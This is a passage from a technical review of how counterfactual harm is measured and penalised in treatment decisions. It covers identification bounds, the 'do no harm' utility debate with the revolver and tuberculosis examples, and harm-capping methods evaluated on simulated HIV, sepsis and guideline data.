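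They object that if the default is no treatment, leaving everybody untreated can never count as harm. Someone who minimised harm would then let half the patients die rather than use Treatment 2, under which only 20% die. This is a strong objection to minimising harm alone, but a weaker one to Richens and colleagues' own rule, which also counts the average outcome. With survival worth 1, no treatment scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1β, so the rule prefers no treatment only if β is above 3.

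Choosing a default outcome is not obviously easier than choosing a default action. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient whose medication gives a stable but limited life, worth 0.5. Surgery would restore full health, worth 1, but might kill the patient. Suppose the chance of death is 10%. If the default is full health, medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery causes an expected harm of 0.1. If the patient has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication causes no harm and surgery causes an expected harm of 0.05. Changing the default therefore changes which option causes less expected harm, even though the treatments and their risks stay the same.

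Beckers and colleagues also let the decision-maker adjust the probabilities. They apply a weighting function w to the probability of each possible case, multiply the result by the harm in that case, and add up the products. Their example is a driverless car that can travel at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, or at 80% of the limit, with half that chance. A fast, safe trip is worth 1, a slow, safe trip 0.9 and death −1,000,000. Expected harm is lower at the slower speed. Yet they assume that most people would want the faster speed even after seeing the numbers, and a w that treats such tiny probabilities as zero gives the same answer.

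Beckers and colleagues use the same device on a puzzle by the philosopher Alastair Norcross. One premature death seems worse than five million moderate headaches, and the headaches seem worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death by driving to a pharmacy for medication. But if the same number of people run the same risk from a poisonous gas, that seems worse than one death. Beckers and colleagues reply that these judgements are not circular, because people ignore the familiar risk of driving and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas.

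That is a doubtful guide for policy, even though people may well think that way, because each risk would kill five people on average. Beckers and colleagues accept that a policymaker has to balance how people do weigh risks against how they should. A w that ignores small probabilities also removes the main reason for using expected excess loss, which is that it counts rare disasters. Because w applies to each case separately, a modeller who splits a likely case into many unlikely ones can change the total, even though the risk is the same.

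### Nobody experiences both actions

Both measures of counterfactual harm depend on how each patient's outcome with treatment compares with the same patient's outcome without it. A clinical trial cannot show this, because each patient is either treated or untreated. It shows only how outcomes vary within each group.

Suppose 60% of untreated patients recover and 70% of treated patients do. Let h be the share of patients who would recover only without the treatment.

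| | Would recover if treated | Would not recover if treated |
|---|---|---|
| Would recover if untreated | 60% − h | h |
| Would not recover if untreated | 10% + h | 30% − h |

The trial fixes the row and column totals but leaves h free. None of the four shares can be negative, so h lies between 0% and 30%. At one extreme, the treatment cures an extra 10% of patients and harms nobody. At the other, it cures 40% and harms 30%. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) gives the general formula. If p₀ is the recovery rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it, h is at least max(0, p₀ − p₁) and at most min(p₀, 1 − p₁). These bounds are sharp, meaning that both extremes fit the trial's results perfectly. A larger trial would measure p₀ and p₁ more precisely but could not narrow the range.

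Richens and colleagues describe two treatments that each raise survival from 50% to 80%. These rates are consistent with either treatment harming anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. The harm rates of 0% and 10% come from the description of how the treatments work.

With yes/no outcomes the two measures agree, so the score for treating everyone is 10% − βh, in units of one recovery per patient. If β is below one third, the score is positive for every possible h and the doctor can treat. For any higher β, the right decision depends on h, which cannot be determined from the trial.

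Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, consider any loss function that depends on a person's outcomes under all the available actions. They prove that ideal data are enough to rank every pair of policies only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve one of those outcomes, plus perhaps a term that the decision does not affect. A rule that gives harm more weight than an equal benefit is not additive, so even ideal data cannot rank every pair of policies under a harm charge or a positive loss weight. When there are only two actions, every additive loss ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary loss based on actual outcomes.

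A little more is possible with three or more actions. Koch and Imai imagine a judge who can release an arrestee, impose supervision or order detention. The judge can penalise detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released, because that penalty depends on only one unseen outcome. An extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented depends on the outcomes under both release and supervision, and no one can determine from data how often that happens.

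Information about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose 60% of patients recover without the treatment and 70% with it, and a blood test divides them into two equal groups. The treatment raises recovery from 95% to 100% in the first group and from 25% to 40% in the second. It cannot harm anyone in the first group, because everyone there recovers with it. It can harm at most 25% of the second group, because only 25% would recover without it. The upper bound for all patients therefore falls from 30% to 12.5%.

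### The worst case for each measure

When outcomes are amounts instead of yes or no, the chance of harm and the size of harm depend differently on the correlation between a person's outcomes with and without treatment, which the data don't determine. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 under each action, and the treatment raises the mean by 1. If a person's two outcomes jointly follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the change Y₁ − Y₀ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)). The formulas from the section on risk-aversion parameters then give both measures.

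| Correlation between a person's two outcomes | Harm probability | Expected excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

As the correlation falls from 0 to −1, the probability of harm rises by less than a third, while expected excess loss doubles. A lower correlation spreads the changes out, which makes existing losses larger and harms additional people.

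A correlation of −1 pairs the best untreated outcome with the worst treated one, the second best with the second worst, and so on. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) use a known mathematical result to show that this pairing always gives the largest possible expected excess loss. It doesn't always give the largest probability of harm, as a case with three patients shows. Their outcomes are 2, 4 and 6 without treatment and 3, 5 and 7 with it, but we don't know which untreated outcome belongs to the same patient as which treated one.

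| Pairing (untreated → treated) | Patients worse off | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2→3, 4→5, 6→7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2→7, 4→5, 6→3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2→7, 4→3, 6→5 | 2 | 2 |

The total loss is largest only if the patient with the most to lose gets the worst outcome, but harming as many patients as possible means making each one only slightly worse off, because a patient who loses a lot takes a low outcome that could have gone to someone else.

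The same is true of the bell curves. If the top 62% of untreated outcomes are paired, in order, with the bottom 62% of treated outcomes, everyone in this group ends up slightly worse off, while the remaining 38% move from the worst untreated outcomes to the best treated ones. The probability of harm is then 0.62, the highest that any pairing allows and twice the figure for a correlation of −1. But expected excess loss is only 0.15, compared with a maximum of 0.40. The two measures cannot both reach their maximum under the same pairing, so someone who penalises both and uses the upper bound for each will overstate the danger.

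The lower bound is zero for both measures here, since the treatment could raise everybody's outcome by exactly 1. Scauda and colleagues point out that whenever the treatment first-order stochastically dominates the alternative, outcomes can be paired so that nobody is harmed. So if, for every fixed benchmark, the probability of harm is no higher under the treatment than under the alternative, the data can never prove that the treatment harms anyone in the counterfactual sense.

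Many statisticians consider the worst pairings implausible, because a healthy person tends to do well with or without treatment. If we rule out negative correlation, h can be at most 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% in the yes/no example, down from 30%. In the bell-curve example the limits become 0.24 and 0.20, provided the two outcomes also have a joint bell curve. Scauda and colleagues let the user set a minimum correlation in this way. The assumption is plausible for many diseases, but no trial can test it.

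### The argument for a "do no harm" utility

Ben-Michael and colleagues begin with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a runaway trolley kill five people or steer it onto a side track where it will kill one. Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, and the medical principle "do no harm" seems to express a similar view. The argument for building this view into a decision rule has four premises:

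1. Causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.
2. A decision rule should reflect this, even at some cost in lives.
3. Each patient has a definite outcome under each action, so there is a fact about which patients the treatment would kill.
4. The decision-maker can act sensibly without knowing how many such patients there are.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use a utility function that assigns a gain to treating a patient whom the treatment saves and a larger loss to treating a patient whom it kills. Treating anyone else only adds the cost of the treatment. If the loss is 1 + β times the gain and the treatment is free, the rule is to treat when the average effect exceeds β times the share of patients it kills.

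A numerical example by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, which Scauda and colleagues describe as intensively debated, shows the appeal of comparing harm with what another action would have done. A treatment cuts the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. Among women, it saves 28% and kills nobody. Among men, it saves 49% and kills 21%. These shares are known only because the example adds data from outside the trial. A rule based on average effects gives the same result for both groups. Under a "do no harm" rule with β above 1.33, the women would be treated and the men would not. Scauda and colleagues conclude only that women should come first if there is not enough treatment for everyone.

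The fourth premise is vulnerable to the identification problem. With the earlier recovery rates of 60% and 70%, and harm counted double (β = 1), treating is right if h is below 10% and wrong if it is above, and the trial results are consistent with either. Ben-Michael and colleagues propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to some other policy. Compared with treating nobody, treating could be worse by 20 points (if h is 30%), so the doctor should not treat. Compared with treating everybody, withholding treatment could be worse by 10 points (if h is 0%), so the doctor should treat. Compared with the best decision that someone who knew h would make, treating could be worse by 20 points and withholding treatment by 10, so the doctor should not treat.

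Strzalecki (2026), in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias*, objects that each such method takes a different ethical stance and that we cannot use the data to choose between them. The objection applies to measures of both the probability and the size of harm. When outcomes are amounts rather than yes/no, the problem is worse in one respect for the probability of harm, because the plausible-looking pairing with a correlation of −1 is no longer the worst case.

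### A choice between two revolvers

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, argue against the second and third premises together. In their example, a player has to fire one of two guns at their own head. The current gun kills with probability 1/6 and a new one, independently, with probability 1/7, so anybody who wants to live would switch.

Of every 42 players, 30 would survive with either gun and 1 would die with either. Six would die with the old gun and survive with the new one, and five would survive with the old gun and die with the new one. If saving a life counts for 0.5 and causing a death counts for −1, switching scores

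0.5 × 6/42 − 1 × 5/42 = −1/21

The rule therefore tells the player to keep the deadlier gun. It would do so for any β above 0.2.

This objection applies to both measures, since all harms are equal here. With a fixed benchmark, the harm charge and the loss weight respect first-order dominance, so neither ever leads to choosing the gun with the lower chance of survival. Both lose this property when the benchmark is what would have happened otherwise. In the bell-curve example, a loss weight above about 2.5 could lead to rejecting a treatment that is better at every fixed benchmark.

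Gelman and Mikhaeil attribute the problem to the assumption that each player has a definite outcome with each gun. The spin of the cylinder is random, so there is no particular player whom the new gun would kill. They propose calculating each gun's survival probability first and then applying the asymmetry. Switching then gets a positive score, 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, because it raises everyone's chance of survival.

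Gelman and Mikhaeil would keep the original calculation for a different case with the same numbers, in which an antidote to a snakebite fails for the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition and a new antidote fails for the 1/7 with another, unrelated condition. A doctor might reasonably hesitate to switch, because specific people would die with the new antidote who would have survived with the old one. But Gelman and Mikhaeil also imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6 and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. Although each customer's fate is fixed in advance, the case feels like roulette because nothing important distinguishes the customers the company would lose. So, as they acknowledge, what matters is why one wanted the asymmetry.

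Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the repair is ambiguous. A utility function defined only for people who either live or die can be extended in several ways to cover someone with a 6/7 chance of living. Let y₀ and y₁ be the outcomes with the old and new guns, where 1 is survival and 0 is death. The value of switching can be written as 0.5 if y₁ is larger, −1 if y₀ is larger, and 0 if they are equal, or as 0.5(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁). The two versions agree whenever y₀ and y₁ are 0 or 1. With survival probabilities of 5/6 and 6/7, the first gives 0.5 and favours switching, while the second gives −1/21 and favours the old gun.

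Gelman and Mikhaeil say that utilities of this kind violate the axioms of expected utility and so might allow a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive but together lose money. Koch and colleagues answer this by proving that the axioms hold if a person's preferences cover what would have happened as well as what did. Violations appear only when an observer describes the choices in terms of actual outcomes alone.

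The proof settles whether the rule is consistent, but a consistent rule can still give terrible advice, as it does to the player with the revolver. Koch and colleagues argue that advice based on the same numbers looks reasonable elsewhere. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if a judge released them and 6/7 would if the judge set cash bail. Bail would then prevent rearrest for about 14% and cause it for about 12%, and a judge who is wary of state coercion might prefer release. Many people would agree with the judge, but perhaps for the simpler reason that bail burdens everyone who has to pay it. Counting that burden for each person on bail would also favour release, without considering what would have happened otherwise.

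The revolver example shows that the asymmetry cannot come from the patient's own interests. A patient who cares only about survival will always want the option with the best chance of it. If "do no harm" justifies choosing a different option, the reason must concern the doctor, such as a special responsibility for deaths the doctor causes.

### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a problem that arises with more than two treatments and more than two outcomes. They imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill, and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

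| Treatment | Outcomes and ranks |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop milder drug resistance (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics make between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients worse off and the rest better off, so they help at least as many people as they harm. The figures are the same for weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics make between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment would. A doctor who always switched to the option that helped more people than it harmed would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, then back to no treatment.

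This objection applies to counting people, not to measuring amounts. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference between two means, and a ranking by means cannot be circular. If the ranks are used as scores, all three treatments have a mean of 3.5, so they tie.

The harm charge avoids the circle too, because it subtracts the share harmed from the mean instead of comparing it with the share helped. Suppose the rule approves a switch from treatment A to B and another from B to C. The gain in the mean from A to C is the sum of the gains from those two switches. Anyone worse off under C than under A must be worse off under B than under A, or worse off under C than under B, so the share harmed by switching directly from A to C is at most the sum of the shares harmed by the two switches. The rule therefore approves the direct switch too, and since every approved switch raises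 the mean, no series of them can lead back to A. The same reasoning works for a loss weight. Other counterfactual utilities can produce circles, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, if the benchmark changes with the pair of options.

Sawant and Stensrud attribute the circle to using the share of patients who benefit, which doesn't reflect how much each patient benefits. Strong antibiotics can save a sixth of patients from death, while weak antibiotics can spare a sixth of patients some side effects, and by this measure the two benefits are equal. Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition they call interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if it lowers expected utility. Applying it doesn't require knowing which patients would have done better under which treatment.

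Averaging outcomes requires someone to put numbers on them. Sawant and Stensrud give two scales that both respect the ranking of the six outcomes. One assigns them 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, which makes strong antibiotics the best choice and no treatment the worst. The other assigns them 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, which reverses the order of the treatments. Expected excess loss also depends on the scale. The loss from giving strong antibiotics instead of nothing averages between 0.7 and 1 on the first scale and between 2.3 and 3.5 on the second. The share of patients worse off is between 1/3 and 1/2 on both, because it depends only on how the outcomes are ranked. A doctor who can rank outcomes but cannot say how much worse one is than another can still use harm probability, though not with a harm charge, which needs a mean.

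### The drug that came first

Strzalecki's main objection is to the first premise, or at least to how widely it applies. In the example, a drug from 1926 saves 10% of patients with a disease, and one from 2026 saves 20%. If the patients whom the old drug saves would all die on the new one, a rule with β above 1 will keep the old drug, although the new one saves twice as many people. This is the same problem as in the revolver case. Strzalecki then swaps the dates, so that the better drug is the older one, and the rule keeps it. The rule's choice therefore depends on which drug chemists discovered first, which seems irrelevant to avoiding harm.

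There can be good reasons to trust an older drug, such as longer experience of its side effects. Strzalecki replies that these reasons concern evidence and that a model should include them explicitly. One could also define the utility function over the compounds, so that the dates no longer matter. Following the rule would then sacrifice lives because of a chemical difference between two drugs, which seems no better.

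The premise is more persuasive when the alternative is to do nothing. A doctor who gives a drug does something to the patient that a doctor who withholds it does not. Strzalecki thinks there may be a case for the asymmetry here, but asks what "nothing" means. Suppose a patient who leaves without a prescription will probably buy the old compound over the counter. Withholding the new drug then amounts to giving the old one, and the reason for hesitating seems to disappear, even though the doctor does the same thing in both cases.

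This objection applies to both the share of people harmed and the average amount of harm, because both take the benchmark as given. It also applies when outcomes are not simply yes or no. Alice's assistant treated her existing investment as the default. If she had started with 20 times as much in the market, reducing her investment to the amount she actually had invested would have counted as harming her.

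Strzalecki mentions one motive for the asymmetry that still applies in the over-the-counter case. A family may find it easier to sue when a patient dies after treatment than when a patient dies without it. A hospital that fears lawsuits will then withhold the new drug whatever the patient does at home, and the extra weight on harm should be proportional to the cost of a lawsuit. This explains why a hospital might follow such a rule, but it doesn't give the patient a reason to want one.

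## Treatment decisions under the two measures

Most recent methods for safely choosing treatments control the chance of harm. There is much less evidence about how they affect the size of harm.

### A charge on each decision

Li and colleagues study patients who need a series of decisions, such as a monthly choice of HIV drugs. They use the outcome of one reference treatment as the benchmark. For patients in a given condition, another treatment's "harm rate" is the harm probability for their next outcome, and its "harm value" is the expected excess loss.

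In the paper's opening example, four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication twice. Surgery both times gives a total outcome of 30 but causes harm in half of the eight decisions. Switching to medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and the share of harmful decisions to a quarter. Since the switch prevents two harms and lowers the total by 1, any penalty above 0.5 per harm favours it.

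For real records, the method has two stages. The first adjusts the data:

1. For each condition and treatment, estimate the mean and standard deviation of the outcome.
2. Assume a correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments, since no data can reveal it.
3. Calculate the harm rate from these figures with the bell-curve formula given earlier.
4. Subtract b times the harm rate from every recorded outcome.

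The second stage is fitted Q-iteration, a standard learning algorithm. It starts with a rough estimate of the long-run value of each treatment in each condition. For every record, it adds the adjusted outcome to the highest estimated value in the patient's next condition, discounted for delay. It then fits a model to these totals, uses the model as the new estimate, and repeats. The final policy picks the treatment with the highest estimated value.

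Suppose the reference drug has a mean outcome of 4 and a new drug a mean of 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation between the two outcomes is 0, the new drug's harm rate is 0.24. A penalty of b = 3 lowers its mean outcome by 0.72, to 4.28, so it still looks better than the reference. A penalty of b = 5 lowers the mean to 3.80, and the reference looks better. But if the correlation is 0.5, the harm rate is 0.16 and the new drug still looks better at b = 5. The analyst's assumption about the correlation can therefore determine which drug looks better.

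Li and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learned policy comes close to the best policy under the penalty in both average outcome and harm rate. The proof requires accurate estimates of the harm rate, and therefore the right correlation, as well as records of everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the results.

The definition of harm is also limited because it compares only the next outcome. A drug that makes a patient feel worse this month but better for years afterwards counts as harmful this month, and the later benefit affects the decision only through the average.

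### Results for simulated patients

Li and colleagues tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 months of records. They grouped the drugs into four combinations and used one as the reference. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 0.268. The treatments in the records had a lower average outcome, 3.345, and a higher harm rate, 0.383.

The table gives the results assuming a correlation of 0. The last two columns show the penalty formula's values, outcome minus b times harm rate, for the reported figures.

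| Harm charge b | Outcome | Harm rate | Cut in harm rate | Penalised score | Penalised score of the policy that ignores harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 | 54% | 4.96 | 5.26 |
| 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 | 70% | 4.71 | 4.72 |
| 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 | 76% | 4.64 | 4.19 |

Li and colleagues report that the method reduces the harm rate by about 70% once b exceeds 3. This is correct when the correlation is 0, but with correlations of 0.5 and 1, setting b to 5 reduces the harm rate by only 59% and 58%, respectively.

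A penalty of b = 3 means giving up at most 3 units of outcome for each unit reduction in the harm rate, but the policy trained with that penalty gave up about 5. Its penalised score was therefore lower than that of the policy that ignored harm. The comparison is rough because the reported averages do not discount later months, whereas the algorithm does. With a correlation of 1, the policy trained at b = 3 scores slightly higher, at 5.31. Still, someone who sets b at 3 may get a more cautious policy than they intended.

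The evaluation has other weaknesses. It uses the months in which a patient's recorded treatment matched the policy's choice, and gives more weight to treatments that doctors rarely used. This does not correct for the policy's earlier choices, which might have left patients in a different condition. The harm rates are also estimates from the model, not observations. Li and colleagues do not explain why the harm rate for the policy that ignores harm is 0.268 at every assumed correlation, although the formula depends on the correlation.

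In two further simulations, the policies were trained on the harm rate, but the results were reported as the average size of harm. The printed formula for this average has no term for whether the policy treats the patient, which may be a slip. In the simpler simulation, the policy that ignored harm had an outcome of 2.304 and an average harm of 0.126. In the main result for the cautious policy, the outcome was 2.264 and the average harm was 0.070, so harm fell by 44% and the outcome by less than 2%.

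The text attributes this result to a charge of 0.5, but a supplementary table lists the same two figures at a charge of 0.1 and very different ones at 0.5.

| Harm charge b | Outcome | Average size of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| 0.7 | 1.402 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |

If this table is right, a penalty of 0.1 gives the best trade-off between outcome and harm. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the outcome by about a quarter. Raising it to 0.9 lowers the outcome much further without reducing the average size of harm. Choosing treatments at random gives an outcome of 1.548, which is better than the policies trained at 0.7 and 0.9, though with more harm.

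A loss weight would at least penalise the quantity reported in these simulations. Li and colleagues derive the formula for it, and the only change to the method would be subtracting β times the harm value in the first stage. They don't test this version, so we can't tell from their experiments which penalty works better.

### Capping the share of patients harmed

A cap on the harm rate avoids the need to choose b. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, a type of patient receives treatment when the benefit rate exceeds (1 + β) times the harm rate. They illustrate the motive for the rule with two groups. A drug helps 80% of the first group and harms 20%. It helps 60% of the second group and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is the same in both, but under the rule the first group receives the drug only if β is below 3, and the second receives it at any β.

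They also cite Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis. In a trial of 1,690 patients, 31% of the control group died within 28 days, and the death rate with the drug was 6 percentage points lower. American regulators approved it in 2001. A separate analysis found that serious bleeding increased by 1.5 percentage points. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2011 after further evidence of adverse effects.

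The case shows why a good average result may not be enough to decide on a treatment, but it does not fit Wu and colleagues' measure well. They define benefit and harm by the same yes/no outcome, so if that outcome is survival, bleeding that a patient survives does not count as harm. The measure would count the share of patients who would live without the drug but die with it. On the trial's figures alone, that share could be anything from zero to 25%.

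There are three proposed ways to apply a cap when the harm rate is unknown. The simplest is to assume the highest harm rate that fits the data for each type of patient, which was 30% in the earlier example with recovery rates of 60% and 70%. Another is to ask experts for a minimum correlation between a patient's two outcomes. A minimum of 0.1 would lower the assumed harm rate in that example from 30% to about 16%.

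The remaining proposal is to trim the worst cases. The analyst finds a level that the upper bound on harm does not exceed for, say, 95% of patients, and lowers any higher bound to that level. Wu and colleagues say that this keeps the true harm rate within the cap with 95% probability, but that seems wrong. Suppose the upper bound is 2% for 95% of patients and 40% for the rest, and treatment helps both groups on average. The method counts everybody at 2%, including the patients who may be in most danger, so under a 2% cap it would treat them all. The true harm rate could then be 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%.

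*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* offers a firmer guarantee by testing, for each new patient, the hypothesis that treatment would do harm. The patient receives treatment only if the p-value, a measure of how well the evidence fits that hypothesis, is at or below the cap. The method calculates the p-value by comparing a score for the new patient with the scores of people in an earlier trial.

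Nobody knows which of those people the treatment would have harmed. However, anyone harmed would have recovered without treatment but not with it. This rules out treated people who recovered and untreated people who did not. The method uses observable proxies of this kind for harm, and it selects the trial group that gives the more precise one.

The guarantee holds for any sample size when the data come from a randomised trial, even if the scoring model is poor. It holds only approximately for data from ordinary practice, where the analyst also needs a good model of either the outcomes or how people came to receive the treatment. The method's developers applied it to an AI-powered intervention meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

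Both kinds of cap apply to the whole population, including people who get no treatment. A 5% cap therefore allows a policy that treats 10% of people to harm up to half of those it treats. A policy that picked 5% of people at random would satisfy the cap even if the treatment harmed every one of them. The methods avoid such policies by also selecting for good average results. But a patient about to be treated needs to know the harm rate among people who receive the treatment, which the cap alone doesn't give.

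Neither method deals with severity, because both assume yes/no outcomes.

### Limits on a total dose or cost

Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, compare a limit on the chance of harm with one that depends on its size. They use "harm" to mean exceeding a fixed treatment budget, such as a total dose or a number of crew-hours, rather than a worse outcome than another treatment would have given. They estimate each plan's chance of success and the distribution of its total resource use, then choose the plan with the highest estimated chance of success among those that meet the limit.

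The first limit is a chance constraint, which might allow at most a 20% chance of exceeding the budget. The second requires the average cost over the worst 20% of cases to be within the budget. This average is the expected shortfall, which differs from expected excess loss because it can include cases that stay within the budget.

Suppose the budget is 10. One plan costs 8 in 90% of cases and 12 in the rest, while another costs 8 in 90% of cases and 50 in the rest. Both satisfy the chance constraint. The average cost over the worst 20% of cases is 10 for the first plan and 29 for the second, so only the first satisfies the limit on expected shortfall. At the same percentage, the limit on expected shortfall is at least as strict as the chance constraint, because the average cost of the worst cases is at least as high as the lowest cost among them.

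They used five test settings. Three are medical: a sepsis simulator, a model of tumour growth, and records of 3,000 intensive-care patients with simulated outcomes. The fourth is aircraft engine maintenance, using real data on wear and an assumed effect for overhauls. The fifth is a trial of Drink Less, an app for cutting down on alcohol, where the budget limits notifications. They compared the two limits in the first four.

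| Setting | Actual chance of overrun under a 20% chance constraint | Actual chance under a 20% limit on expected shortfall | Difference in success rate at the same chance of overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 9.6% | 2.4% | 0.21 points |
| Tumour growth | 10.6% | 1.4% | 0.58 points |
| Intensive care | 11.6% | 3.4% | 0.04 points |
| Engine maintenance | 6.0% | 1.2% | 4.9 points |

The "20%" means different things under the two limits. After adjusting the limits to give the same chance of overrun, Kim and Jang find almost no difference in success in the medical settings. The average 4.9-point difference in engine maintenance favours the limit on expected shortfall, but it depends on a single choice at one budget, where picking the wrong plan loses 56 points. Of the 25 maintenance plans, 23 tie for the best outcome.

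These margins slightly understate the case for limiting expected shortfall, because the rules are matched on the chance of overrun, which is the quantity a chance constraint controls. The comparison doesn't show which rule leads to smaller overruns, and making overruns smaller is the main reason to limit expected shortfall.

They advise using a chance constraint when an overrun is an administrative event whose consequences hardly depend on its size, such as exceeding a crew-hour budget by one shift or three. When the harm grows with the size of the overrun, as with a patient's total exposure to a drug, they recommend the limit on expected shortfall. This advice is sensible, but it follows from what the limits measure, not from the experiments. They add that the percentage for expected shortfall needs adjusting for each setting, whereas managers can state an acceptable chance of overrun directly.

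Either limit lowers the success rate. Under a 20% chance constraint, the success rate was on average between 9.5 and 16.9 percentage points below that of the best plan whose mean cost was within the budget. In the sepsis simulation with a budget of 12 treatments, a rule that checked only the estimated mean cost chose plans with an average 42.7% chance of overrun. The chance constraint reduced this to 12.6%. But the constraint depends on good estimates of each plan's costs. In one test, the statistical model overestimated the costs of some plans and underestimated those of others, and the chosen plans' risk of overrun reached 32%, above the permitted 20%.

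Kim and Jang also explain why a limit on a total is harder to apply than a limit on each step. Suppose a plan has two steps, each with a 50% chance of costing 1 and otherwise free, and the budget is 1. If the steps are independent, the chance of exceeding the budget is 25%. If one coin toss decides both, it is 50%, although each step looks exactly the same as before and the mean cost is still 1. (Expected excess loss doubles too, from 0.25 to 0.5.)

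The harm charge that Li and colleagues use adds up the harm rates of separate months, so it cannot reflect this kind of clustering. The charge is the same whether sixty patients each have one bad month or one patient has sixty.

### Uncertain evidence in treatment guidelines

A panel that writes treatment guidelines faces another kind of uncertainty, because it doesn't know exactly how well each treatment works on average. Panels often rely on network meta-analysis, which combines trials of different pairs of treatments to estimate the effect of every treatment against a common reference, such as a placebo. In *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis*, Ades, Davies and colleagues (2025) propose a cautious way to use these estimates, which they call loss-adjusted expected value. If Δ is a treatment's average advantage over the reference, the adjusted value is

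E[Δ] − E[max(−Δ, 0)]

The second term is an expected excess loss with a benchmark of zero, so this is the loss-weight rule with β = 1. A treatment passes if its expected gains are at least twice its expected losses. Ades and colleagues calculate that an estimated advantage of 1 loses half its value when the standard deviation reaches 2.3 and all of it at 3.6, where the treatment has a 39% chance of being worse than the reference. The rule would rarely stop a panel from recommending a treatment, although they call it conservative.

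The uncertainty here is about the average effect, not differences between patients. If very large trials proved that a drug helps 80% of patients and harms 20%, the penalty would be zero. A panel that wants to limit the number of patients harmed needs a different rule.

In a second step, the panel decides which of the successful treatments to recommend alongside the best one. It sets a threshold T, the smallest difference that matters to patients. A treatment qualifies if its estimated shortfall from the best treatment, plus the expected amount by which the true shortfall exceeds T, is at most T.

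Ades and colleagues compare this with a rule from the GRADE Working Group, which develops methods for guideline panels. As they describe it, a treatment must have at least a 97.5% chance of beating the reference by more than T. If any of the treatments that pass also beats another one by the same test, it moves up a category, and so on. The panel then recommends everything in the top category. (In practice, checks on the quality of the evidence may change the result.)

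The rules were applied to ten analyses behind guidelines from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, each covering between 5 and 41 treatments. A rule that used only the estimated averages recommended between 2 and 14 treatments, with a median of 5. Loss adjustment removed at most three of these, with a median of two. The GRADE rule recommended between 0 and 24 treatments, and in three of the ten analyses it left out the treatment with the best estimated average.

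Its results also depend heavily on the 97.5% threshold. For more severe depression, that threshold leaves nothing to recommend, while 85% gives six treatments.

An analysis of treatments for quitting smoking shows how the rules differ. The reference is a placebo, and T is about 14 percentage points in the second step. The table lists some of the treatments.

| Treatment | Estimated increase in quitting (points) | Standard deviation | Average only | Loss-adjusted | GRADE |
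|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bupropion with long- and short-acting nicotine replacement | 30 | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E-cigarette with nicotine replacement | 23 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long- and short-acting nicotine replacement | 19 | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bupropion with one type of nicotine replacement | 11 | 3 | No | No | No |
| Bupropion alone | 9 | 1 | No | No | Yes |

The GRADE rule accepts bupropion alone but rejects a combination with a higher estimated effect. The combination's estimate is less precise, so its chance of beating the placebo by a large enough margin is 96.3%, just below the required threshold.

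Loss adjustment also has an odd result, which Ades and colleagues don't discuss. It drops the two types of nicotine replacement, whose effect is fairly well established, and keeps the much less certain treatments above them, though a cautious panel would surely want to keep a reliable option when the top treatment is in doubt. Nicotine replacement is an estimated 11 points behind the top treatment, and uncertainty about that gap adds about 4 more, which takes it past the limit of 14. Most of this uncertainty comes from the top treatment's standard deviation of 12. If the panel knew the top treatment's effect exactly, the adjusted gap would be only about 12 points, and nicotine replacement would stay on the list.

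### Testing the criteria for a valid ranking

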